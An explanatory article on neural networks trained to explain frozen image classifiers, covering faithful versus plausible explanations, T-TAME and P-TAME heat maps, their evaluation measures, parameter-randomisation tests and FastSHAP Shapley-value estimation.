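# Neural networks that explain other neural networks: attached and separately trained explainers, and how they mislead

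## What an explainer network is and how it connects to a trained model

An explainer network is a neural network that engineers train to explain the decisions of another neural network, called the backbone. They add the explainer after the backbone can already do its job, which might be sorting photographs into categories, flagging disease on X-rays or writing text. For a given decision, the explainer produces something a person can understand quickly, such as a heat map over the image (a grid of scores marking the regions that supposedly mattered), a score for each input feature, or a sentence.

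Demand for such explanations comes from fields where somebody has to justify a decision. *P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) lists healthcare, journalism and law enforcement. Even a highly accurate model may need explaining, as a medical case retold in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows. Neural networks were much better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare badly. But in the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, because hospitals had treated them faster and more closely on account of their higher risk. A model relying on that pattern would have rated them as safe.

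### What a trained network computes

An image classifier starts from pixel values, which for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels means about 150,000 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using learned weights and passes the result to the next. The output of a layer is called a feature map, and the numbers in it are features. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a feature map is a stack of grids that keep the layout of the picture. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and deeper layers respond to more meaningful content. A vision transformer, the newer design, divides the picture into square patches. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) uses a version with 196 patches, in which each layer produces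 a list of 768 numbers for every patch, plus one extra list for the final classification.

The last layer gives one raw score, a logit, for each class. The network turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Chest X-ray classifiers usually give a separate probability for each disease instead, since one patient can have several.

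A language model does something similar with text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The final layer uses the activation at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

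Anyone with a model's weights can print every number in its computation. The printout would be a complete explanation, but too long to be useful to a human reader. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per picture. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of this, and it can mislead if it keeps the wrong parts.

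Training a network means gradually adjusting its weights to reduce some measure of error. Freezing it means keeping its weights fixed, so a frozen backbone gives the same output for the same input before, during and after the explainer's training. Engineers can still run it on new inputs, copy its activations, and calculate how its output would respond to small changes in the input. Explainer training depends on these operations.

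### Explaining afterwards or training both together

An explanation is post hoc if the model it explains is already trained and stays unaltered. The alternative is joint training, in which engineers build an explanation module into the model and train the two together, so the module affects what the model learns.

People want post hoc explainers partly because an unchanged backbone cannot lose accuracy. Users can therefore pick the best classifier available, even if it was not built to be explained. Joint training may lower accuracy, but it does not always do so. Camburu cites a review-sentiment model that lost no accuracy when an explanation module was added, and a commonsense question-answering model that improved when it also learned from written explanations. Many models are also already in use, and it seems obvious to me that people who rely on one want an explanation of that model.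 Joint training produces a different classifier and explains that one instead, which is why Ntrougkas and colleagues do not compare T-TAME directly with jointly trained methods. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), training is also likely to require more computation when more networks have to learn together.

The argument for joint training is that an explanation may be more useful if the model learned with it from the start. Cynthia Rudin goes further in her objection to post hoc methods. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a milder version of her objection, that post hoc methods can succeed but standard training does nothing to guarantee that they will.

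The two approaches differ in how the parts are trained, and the same design can be used for either. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes a system in which one part selects input features and another predicts from the selection. Engineers can train both parts from scratch, or fix the classifier and train only the selector. With a fixed classifier, training the selector on the true labels finds features that are informative about the task, while training it on the classifier's own outputs finds features that reproduce the classifier's behaviour, including the mistakes that someone trying to understand the classifier needs to see.

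Published labels are unreliable here, so it is safer to check whether the backbone's weights changed. Camburu classes a 2018 system by Kim and colleagues, which writes reasons for a self-driving car's actions, as a model that explains itself. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the same system among those whose explanation module came after the main model. They also reserve "post-hoc" for methods that analyse only the main model's output, and put separately trained modules in their own category.

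### What the explainer takes in and what it learns from

Most explainers can be classified by what they take as input and what their training rewards. These two properties are independent.

An integrated explainer takes the frozen backbone's internal features as input. A separate explainer has its own feature extractor and sees only the input and the backbone's output, so it works with any backbone, including one whose internals are inaccessible. Camburu worries that methods of this kind can learn correlations between inputs and predictions that do not match the model's inner workings. Access to the internals does not solve this problem, because a layer holds more information than the network needs for its own decision, and an explainer can use the extra information. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which features from a network trained to classify objects also served to distinguish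 bird species and kinds of scene.

Training offers at least four possibilities:

- **The backbone's response to altered inputs.** The explainer proposes a heat map, the training program hides the parts of the image with low scores, and the backbone classifies what remains. The explainer earns a better score if the backbone's original decision survives.
- **A quantity defined in advance.** The usual example is the Shapley value, a measure of each feature's contribution to the output. Exact calculation is infeasible for images and large networks, so a trained network can estimate it. The formula fixes the right answer, but whether it answers the user's question is another matter.
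- **Human-written explanations.** The explainer learns to write what people wrote about similar inputs.
- **The rebuilding of an activation.** The explainer describes an activation in words, and a second network tries to recover the activation from the words alone.

| Example | What it takes in | What its training rewards | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-TAME | Feature maps from several layers | Backbone's response to masked images | Frozen |
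| P-TAME | The image, through a second classifier | Backbone's response to masked images | Frozen |
| Shapley value predictor | Usually the input alone | Closeness to a quantity defined in advance | Frozen |
| Barratt's bird explainer (2017) | Activations from all layers | Similarity to human-written sentences | Trained jointly, according to Rodis and colleagues |
| Activation verbalizer | One activation of a language model | Rebuilding of that activation | Frozen |

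T-TAME and P-TAME are trained the same way but take different inputs, so the two questions are separate. The verbalizer in the last row comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the verbalizer's descriptions to rebuild the activations. It does this because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description against it directly.

The word "integrated" has a second use in the literature. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) applies it to explanations that are part of the prediction process, where one model learns to predict and explain jointly. In the first sense, an integrated explainer such as T-TAME does not change the model it explains.

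### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. This form of the distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Camburu's definition of faithfulness, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), includes a warning against confusing it with good reasons for the right answer, since a model may have reached that answer some other way.

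An explanation can convince a doctor and still be false about the classifier it explains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier learned from the X-rays of two hospitals. One hospital treats far more pneumonia, and its technicians place a metal marker in the corner of every X-ray, so the classifier relies on the marker. Painting over the marker lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.1, while painting over the lungs leaves it at 0.9. Suppose also that one explainer draws a heat map highlighting the lower right lung, and another writes, "Pneumonia is likely because fluid fills the lower right lung." A doctor would find both convincing, because a radiologist would look in the same place and give the same reason. Both are false accounts of the classifier even if the patient does have fluid in that lung, because the fluid did not affect the output. A faithful heat map would highlight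 only the marker, and the doctor would probably think the software was broken.

Ordinary training can produce the false sentence. An explainer trained on radiologists' reports learns to write like a radiologist, but the radiologists never saw the classifier at work. Jacovi and Goldberg say that in text generators trained on human explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Giving the explainer the classifier's internal features might even help it make the error, if those features encode the fluid as well as the marker. Training it on the classifier's responses to masked images at least discourages the error, because in this example only the marker changes the probability.

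The marker has a real precedent in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which studied X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token in the corner. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 at a third hospital system. This is strong evidence that a shortcut was available and that the network's performance did not generalize to the third system. It does not prove that the token affected the diagnoses, since most regions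 of the image carried traces of the hospital.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* provides more direct evidence from an experiment that swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a negative image. Giving an image a marker more common among positive images raised its predicted odds of disease, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

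Highlighting in the corner of an image doesn't prove that the model relies on that corner either. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one attention head (a component that weights some patches of an image more than others) favoured corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled that head in a diagnostic classifier, 4.9% of predictions changed for the affected images and 5.2% for the rest. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the experiment can't rule out that the text had little influence on the diagnoses.

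Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly heat maps concentrated on the chest. The maps came from standard formulas and sampling methods, not from trained explainers. For the convolutional network's positive findings at the training hospital, this concentration separated right from wrong with a score of 0.484, no better than guessing, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the maps scored 0.618, but confidence again scored higher. This is a test of correctness, not faithfulness. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

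A doctor cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will pass every test, because every explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

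## Explainers that draw heat maps for a frozen image classifier

The simplest way to find out which parts of a picture matter to a classifier is to cover some of them and see whether its output changes. RISE, a popular method of this kind, runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture, then averages the masks into a heat map, weighting each mask by the classifier's confidence on that copy. RISE needs no access to the classifier's internals, but Ntrougkas and colleagues count 8,000 runs of ResNet-50 for a single heat map, which is far too slow for real-time use. A trained explainer moves this work into training, after which it draws a heat map for any new picture in a single forward pass.

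Speed alone would be a weak reason to train a second network, because fast methods already existed. The best known, Grad-CAM, calculates in one pass how the output responds to small changes in the network's features. But these gradients are noisy, and they can shrink to almost nothing even for features that the decision depends on. Another option is to search for a good mask for each picture separately. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, objected that such a search usually takes more than 100 iterations and overfits, so that the mask reflects the quirks of one picture rather than the classifier's general behaviour. A later comparison by Ntrougkas and colleagues supports this objection. They compared Opti-CAM, which fits its map to each picture separately, with seven other methods on ResNet-50. Opti-CAM scored best when the classifier saw the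 picture through the whole mask, but worst when the classifier saw only the 15% of pixels that the mask ranked highest.

Nobody has to decide in advance what the right heat map looks like, either, because the training signal is the frozen backbone's response to the masked picture. For the pneumonia classifier that relies on a metal marker, training should push the explainer to highlight the marker, even if a radiologist would prefer a different heat map.

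### From the first masking model to T-TAME

Dabkowski and Gal's masking model takes a picture and a class and produces a mask. They wanted the mask to mark both the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. These regions can differ a lot. In a picture of several seals, a classifier was over 90% confident from part of one whiskered face alone, but removing the evidence meant covering a much larger area. Their loss therefore rewarded small, smooth masks that kept the classifier confident in the class when it saw only the marked region and made it lose that confidence when it saw only the rest.

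Each of three classifiers had its own masking model, trained on 250,000 pictures. Each masking model extracted features with its own pretrained ResNet-50 and did not need access to the classifier after training, so it was already a separate explainer.

Dabkowski and Gal ran into two problems that also matter for later systems. First, a finely detailed mask could change the classifier's answer through adversarial patterns, which are changes too faint for people to notice. One such mask stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat that looked unchanged. They responded with the smoothness term and by varying what filled the hidden areas, using a blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with noise the other half. Second, the masking model learned to ignore the class it received and mark the main object. They fixed this by supplying a fake class 30% of the time and rewarding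 an empty mask in those cases.

*Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) attached an explanation module, sometimes called XNN, to a frozen classifier. XNN compresses one layer of the classifier into a few numbers rather than producing masks. A weighted sum of these numbers can reproduce the classifier's score for one class. If that were the module's only task, it could just copy the score, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing, so it must also rebuild part of the original layer. An existing technique then traces each number back to the picture as a heat map. For a European goldfinch, the two main numbers corresponded to golden feathers and a red forehead.

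Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019) returned to masks in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, but gave the explainer the frozen network's own features. They tested the method on photographs, film reviews and molecules. Masking the reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. Masking the molecules slightly reduced a network's error in predicting solubility, from 0.846 to 0.831. A mask can improve predictions by removing distractions, but it can also pass on the explainer's own predictions, a failure called encoding.

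T-TAME descends directly from L-CAM, which Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022) introduced in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*. L-CAM is one of the simplest trained explainers possible. It computes a weighted sum of the feature maps in the backbone's last convolutional layer, with one learned set of weights per class. Its maps suggested that a classifier recognised "rugby ball" mainly from the players and the pitch, and the classifier did fail on pictures of the ball without them. Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2023), in *TAME*, added features from earlier layers, and T-TAME extended the method to vision transformers.

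### How T-TAME and P-TAME draw a heat map

Both systems learn from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. For each picture, T-TAME's training goes through these steps:

1. The frozen backbone classifies the picture. T-TAME copies the feature maps from three of the later layers and records the predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong.
2. Each feature map enters its own feature branch. A 1×1 convolution computes new weighted sums of the features at each position, without mixing positions. The branch then normalises the result, adds the original features back in, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to match the largest of the three.
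3. The fusion module stacks the three outputs, and another 1×1 convolution turns them into 1,000 grids, one per class. A sigmoid function squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. For ResNet-50, each grid has 28 × 28 cells.
4. The program takes the grid for the predicted class, enlarges it to the size of the picture and multiplies the picture by it. Pixels under a value of 1 stay as they are, and pixels under a value of 0 disappear.
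5. The backbone classifies the masked picture. The program computes the loss and adjusts the weights of the branches and the fusion module, but not those of the backbone.

A vision transformer has no grids, so T-TAME discards the extra list that the transformer uses for classification and arranges the remaining 196 lists, one per patch, in a 14 × 14 grid. After training, T-TAME keeps only the first three steps. It also replaces the sigmoid with a rescaling that sets the lowest value in each map to 0 and the highest to 1.

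P-TAME instead takes its features from four blocks of a ResNet-18, a small classifier that is also frozen, and otherwise uses the same branches, fusion module and masking. Its maps are finer, at 56 × 56 cells, and its design doesn't depend on the backbone's architecture. But training still sends gradients back through the backbone, so P-TAME would not work as described on a classifier that outsiders can only query over the internet.

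### What the loss rewards

The loss has three terms, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their relative importance:

loss = λ₁ × cross-entropy + λ₂ × area + λ₃ × variation

The cross-entropy is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the backbone gives its original class when it sees the masked picture. It is about 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. The area term is the average of the map's values after raising each to a power. T-TAME uses a power of 0.3, so a cell with a value of 0.1 adds half as much to the area term as a cell with a value of 1. This encourages the explainer to switch unneeded cells off completely. The variation term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring cells.

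Without the cross-entropy term, the backbone would have no influence on training, and a blank map would minimize the loss because it has no area and no variation.

Without the area term, the explainer could leave the whole picture visible, which preserves the prediction and leaves no variation to penalize. A similar problem arose during the development of TAME, when training on cross-entropy gave wide masks that covered most of the picture, according to Computer Vision News' *TAME* (2023). Gkartzonika and colleagues measured the effect by training L-CAM on cross-entropy alone. When ResNet-50 then saw only the half of the pixels that the map ranked highest, its confidence fell by 39.9% on average, compared with 29.1% when L-CAM was trained with the full loss. They removed the area and variation terms together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

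Without the variation term, the map could break up into scattered specks, which are well suited to forming the adversarial patterns that Dabkowski and Gal found. The coarse grid gives some protection, because enlarging it from 28 × 28 cells to the size of the picture smooths the map.

T-TAME and P-TAME apply the area and variation terms to maps for the predicted class and for randomly chosen other classes, but they apply the cross-entropy only to the predicted class. This matters when comparing maps for different classes. For example, Ntrougkas and colleagues show a picture of a spoonbill with one map for "spoonbill" and another for "flamingo", the runner-up for two of the backbones. When the backbone classifies a training picture as a spoonbill, training doesn't check that picture's flamingo map against the backbone, so the flamingo map is extrapolated from pictures that the backbone did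 classify as flamingos.

### Four measures of a heat map

Average Drop measures how much confidence the backbone loses when it sees the masked picture. If *p* is its original confidence and *p*′ its confidence after masking, the drop for one picture is max(0, *p* − *p*′) / *p*, and Average Drop is the mean over all test pictures. Lower is better. Here is the calculation for three invented pictures:

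| Picture | Confidence before masking | Confidence after masking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Fox | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.90 = 10% |

The Average Drop is (25 + 0 + 10) / 3, or about 11.7%. The dog's gain counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the losses. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of pictures on which confidence rises, and higher is better. Here it is one in three, or 33.3%. The P-TAME paper prints the Average Drop formula without dividing by *p*, which would give 9.7% here. This is probably a typo, because the paper repeats several of T-TAME's scores to the last digit.

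A mask that hides nothing gets a perfect Average Drop of 0% and the worst possible Increase in Confidence, also 0%, so researchers report both. They also calculate each at several thresholds. At 100%, the backbone receives the image masked by the whole map, and at 15% it receives only the highest-ranked 15% of the pixels. The threshold can reverse a result. Removing one connection from T-TAME's branches improved Average Drop on ResNet-50 from 7.81% to 5.70% at the 100% threshold, but worsened it from 78.58% to 89.32% at 15%.

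The other two measures test only the ranking of the pixels. MoRF (most relevant first) removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, and LeRF (least relevant first) removes those it ranks lowest. The P-TAME experiments removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and recorded how often the backbone's prediction stayed the same. A good map has a low MoRF score, because removing the important pixels soon changes the prediction, and a high LeRF score. Both measures replace the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, because a flat colour would leave the outline of the removed region visible, and the outline alone can reveal the class.

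The scores depend heavily on how the hidden pixels are filled in. T-TAME makes them black for convolutional networks and the dataset's average colour for vision transformers. When Ntrougkas and colleagues used the transformer procedure on ResNet-50, Average Drop at the 50% threshold rose from 27.88% to 73.56%. These scores therefore partly measure the backbone's reaction to an odd-looking picture rather than the quality of the map.

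### How the two designs compare

All the scores below are percentages from the P-TAME paper by Ntrougkas and colleagues, which tested each method on 2,000 pictures.

| Backbone and method | Average Drop at 100% | Average Drop at 15% | Increase in Confidence at 100% | MoRF | LeRF | Cells in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, T-TAME | 7.81 | 78.58 | 54.00 | 24.61 | 68.89 | 784 |
| ResNet-50, P-TAME | 8.35 | 77.53 | 50.00 | 26.13 | 71.27 | 3,136 |
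| ResNet-50, RISE | 11.12 | 82.05 | 46.15 | 23.42 | 73.74 | 49 |
| ViT-B-16, T-TAME | 8.19 | 72.89 | 38.35 | 24.66 | 74.97 | 196 |
| ViT-B-16, P-TAME | 7.50 | 62.69 | 47.47 | 33.89 | 73.01 | 3,136 |

On ResNet-50, P-TAME and T-TAME score similarly, and each does better on some measures. P-TAME needs 46.42 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs), compared with 104.89 billion for T-TAME. Both need far less computation than RISE, which takes 8,000 forward passes. But RISE has the best MoRF and LeRF of all the methods tested on ResNet-50. The trained explainers beat it on Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, the measures most like their training loss. This is good evidence that training worked as intended, but weaker evidence that the maps are better explanations.

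The results on the vision transformer, ViT-B-16, are more mixed. P-TAME beats T-TAME on Average Drop and Increase in Confidence at every threshold, by up to ten percentage points. But its MoRF score is nine points worse than T-TAME's, and also worse than Grad-CAM's 27.65%. So P-TAME is good at finding regions that are enough for the transformer to make its decision, but less good at finding the pixels whose removal would change it.

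Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute most of P-TAME's weakness on the ranking measures to its fine grid, since 3,136 cells are harder to rank than 196. Their test of this on ResNet-50 was inconclusive. They replaced the ResNet-18 with two other small classifiers that give maps of only 49 cells, and MoRF improved to 24.28% with one but worsened to 26.77% with the other. Another possible reason is that neither system's loss includes Dabkowski and Gal's fourth term, which rewarded masks whose removal destroyed the prediction. T-TAME also lacks that term but still ranks the transformer's pixels well, which may be because it has access to the backbone's features.

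The P-TAME paper lists the wrong figures for RISE on the vision transformer. It gives an Average Drop of 38.09%, but in the T-TAME paper that score belongs to another method, Score-CAM, and RISE gets 13.52%. The rows in P-TAME's table seem to be misaligned. P-TAME still wins, but by much less than the table shows.

P-TAME also depends on having a suitable second classifier. When its developers used a ResNet-18 trained on a small, 10-class subset of ImageNet, Average Drop at 15% worsened from 77.53% to 84.27%, and LeRF worsened from 71.27% to 64.53%. They call the need for a classifier trained on the backbone's original data an important limitation. Companies often keep their training data private, so this requirement could rule out many of the backbones that people most want explained.

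### How a P-TAME map depends on the backbone

After training, the backbone affects a P-TAME map only by choosing the class. The ResNet-18 turns the picture into features, the trained branches and fusion module turn those features into 1,000 maps, and the backbone's prediction determines which map the user sees. Two backbones that predict the same class for a picture would get the same map from the same explainer.

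Suppose a hospital trains P-TAME on the pneumonia classifier that relies on metal markers, and the explainer correctly learns to highlight them. If the hospital then retrains the classifier to ignore the markers without retraining the explainer, P-TAME will keep highlighting the marker for every pneumonia diagnosis. P-TAME can also mislead when the classifier hasn't changed. If the classifier relies on the marker in most X-rays and on the lungs in a few, P-TAME can explain those few correctly only if the ResNet-18's features distinguish them from the rest. T-TAME has an advantage here because it reads the classifier's own features for the picture it explains.

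Ntrougkas and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the ResNet-18 only has to supply varied features, while the part they train is responsible for reflecting the backbone's reasoning. The masking scores give this some support, because they come from pictures outside the training set and measure the backbone's real response to each mask, however the explainer produced it. A user can run the same check on a single picture by giving the masked version to the backbone, which takes one more forward pass. This can confirm that the highlighted region is enough for the decision, though another region might be enough too.

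It is hard to tell whether the maps capture what is particular to one backbone. When an object is easy to locate, P-TAME's maps for VGG-16 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-50 and the vision transformer look similar. The three classifiers may rely on the same region, or the explainer may have learned to outline objects regardless of what the backbone does. Dabkowski and Gal's masks for ResNet-50 located objects with an error rate of 36.7%, close to the 34.3% of a network trained on human-drawn boxes. Ntrougkas and colleagues consider it a strength that P-TAME highlights the whole object where there is one, but this shows only that the maps are plausible. Their T-TAME paper warns against confusing an explanation of a decision with the location of an object.

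### The parameter-randomisation test

A standard test checks whether a heat map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew heat maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and drew the maps again. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains learned behaviour should change substantially. A map that stays the same must come from the picture or the network's architecture. This worry is realistic because a simple edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces images much like some popular heat maps.

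Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however many layers were random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero when their signs were taken into account. A companion test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

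Later work has cast some doubt on these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images used. On tasks designed so that the experimenters knew which object determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) criticises randomising from the output layer down, and *Sanity Checks Revisited* proposes one version of the test that reduces the effect of noise and another that avoids biased similarity measures.

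The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of the randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one set of maps appeared to fail when judged by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps from before and after randomisation. The same maps appeared to pass when judged by the overlap between their top 10% of patches, which was 0.109, about what chance would give. Researchers still use the test, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

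Researchers can redraw a Grad-CAM map by applying the same formula to the randomised network, but with a trained explainer they must either keep the old explainer or train a new one against the randomised backbone. If they keep P-TAME's old explainer and ask about the same class, the map cannot change, because nothing that produces it has changed. It can change only if the randomised backbone predicts a different class, which makes the program pick a different map. Passing the test would then show only that maps for different classes look different, not whether any of them is true of the backbone.

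Ntrougkas and colleagues report that P-TAME passes the randomisation test, because the similarity between old and new maps fell sharply as soon as they began to randomise ResNet-50. They do not say whether they retrained the explainer or kept the class fixed. The project page for their code lists scripts for training, tuning and printing maps, but none for this test. Retraining would have meant going through about 1.3 million pictures again for every point on their graph, and they would probably have mentioned it. They more likely kept the old explainer. If so, the result is no evidence that P-TAME's maps reflect what ResNet-50 learned.

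T-TAME's version of the test has the same weakness. Ntrougkas and colleagues randomised a vision transformer from the output layer down and showed the maps for one picture. The map shifted markedly once the output layer was random, although T-TAME takes no input from that layer. Unless they retrained the explainer, it produced the same 1,000 class maps as before, and the shift must have come from showing the map for a different class. Randomising layers further down alters the features that T-TAME uses, but these are then unlike any it was trained on, so a meaningless map is unsurprising and is little evidence about the original one.

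A fairer test would repeat the whole procedure on the random network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did this for SEAMS, another method that produces masks, by rerunning every step of mask-making on 100 ImageNet pictures. The regions selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.042, where 1 means identical regions. For P-TAME, this would mean training a new explainer against a randomised ResNet-50 and comparing its maps with the original explainer's maps for the same class. The test would also need a third explainer, trained against the original ResNet-50 from different starting weights, to show how much the maps vary when the backbone stays the same.

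## Explainers trained to predict Shapley values

The masking scores for T-TAME and P-TAME are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the right heat map would have been. Researchers can avoid this problem by first defining importance, usually as the Shapley value, and then training the explainer to compute it. The definition determines the right answer, so they can measure the explainer's error on problems small enough to solve exactly.

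### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the profit of a joint venture among its partners. In an explanation, the input features take the place of the partners, and the backbone's output takes the place of the profit.

Suppose a picture has two regions, A and B. The classifier's probability for "cat" is 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.6 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. A's contribution depends on what is already visible. If A appears first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. If it appears after B, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two gains, 0.55. B adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.3 if it appears after A, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the output with both regions visible and the output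 with both hidden.

For *d* features, let *v*(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = (1/*d*) × Σ [*v*(S and *i*) − *v*(S)] / C(*d* − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*. |S| is the number of features in S, and C(*d* − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out *i*.

The main argument for using Shapley values is that they are the only scores with all four of the following properties. They add up to the total change in output, they treat features with identical effects equally, they give zero to a feature that never changes the output, and a feature's score for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its scores for each output. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a picture with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of visible patches.

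### How FastSHAP trains without knowing the right answers

Shapley values have an equivalent definition that makes it possible to train an explainer to predict them. Each feature gets a score, and the predicted output for any set of visible features is the sum of their scores plus the output with every feature hidden. The Shapley values are the scores that minimize the weighted squared error of these predictions, provided that all the scores add up to the output with every feature visible minus the output with every feature hidden. With *d* features in total, a set S of |S| visible features has weight (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, |S|) × |S| × (*d* − |S|)], so very small and very large sets count most.

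In the example, the only sets left to predict are A alone and B alone, which have equal weight. A alone raises the output by 0.5 and B alone by 0.2. Scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would predict both perfectly but add up to 0.7 instead of the required 0.8. Splitting the missing 0.1 equally minimizes the squared error and gives 0.55 and 0.25 again. Even these exact Shapley values are off by 0.05 for each set, because A and B together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects.

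KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, solves this problem separately for each input by running the backbone on many random sets of visible features. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a single explainer network to solve it for all inputs. Each training step picks an input, a class and a set of visible features at random. It adds up the explainer's scores for those features, compares the sum with the actual rise in the backbone's output, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference, so training doesn't require true Shapley values. Because the class is random, FastSHAP, unlike T-TAME and P-TAME, also learns from the backbone's response for classes that the backbone did not predict.

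The network's scores rarely add up to the right total, so FastSHAP can correct the sum by shifting every score by the same amount. If the network gives A 0.50 and B 0.24 when the total should be 0.8, they fall 0.06 short, and adding 0.03 to each gives 0.53 and 0.27. Jethani and colleagues prove that this shift brings the scores as a whole closer to the true values, although a single score can get worse, as B's does here. They didn't use the shift in their image experiments, so those scores may not add up correctly.

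### What replaces a missing feature

Most classifiers need a complete input, so hidden features have to be replaced with something. By default, FastSHAP trains another network, called a surrogate, to predict the backbone's output for the full input from a partly blanked one. An ideal surrogate would give the backbone's average output over all inputs that share the visible features.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, built an explainer called ViT Shapley. A transformer's attention layers can ignore hidden patches. This and most other removal methods worked without further training when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. With more missing, the outputs drifted from the original predictions unless the classifier was fine-tuned on partial images.

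A simpler option is to replace hidden features with a fixed value, or with values from other inputs chosen at random. The choice can change the right answer completely. Take the pneumonia classifier that relies on a metal marker, and suppose it gives 0.9 with the marker and 0.1 without. Half of all X-rays have the marker, and those X-rays also have a darker background, which the classifier ignores. For an X-ray with both, the exact Shapley values are:

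| What replaces a hidden region | Output with neither visible | Marker only | Background only | Both | Marker's value | Background's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain patch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same region of a random X-ray | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| An ideal surrogate's estimate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

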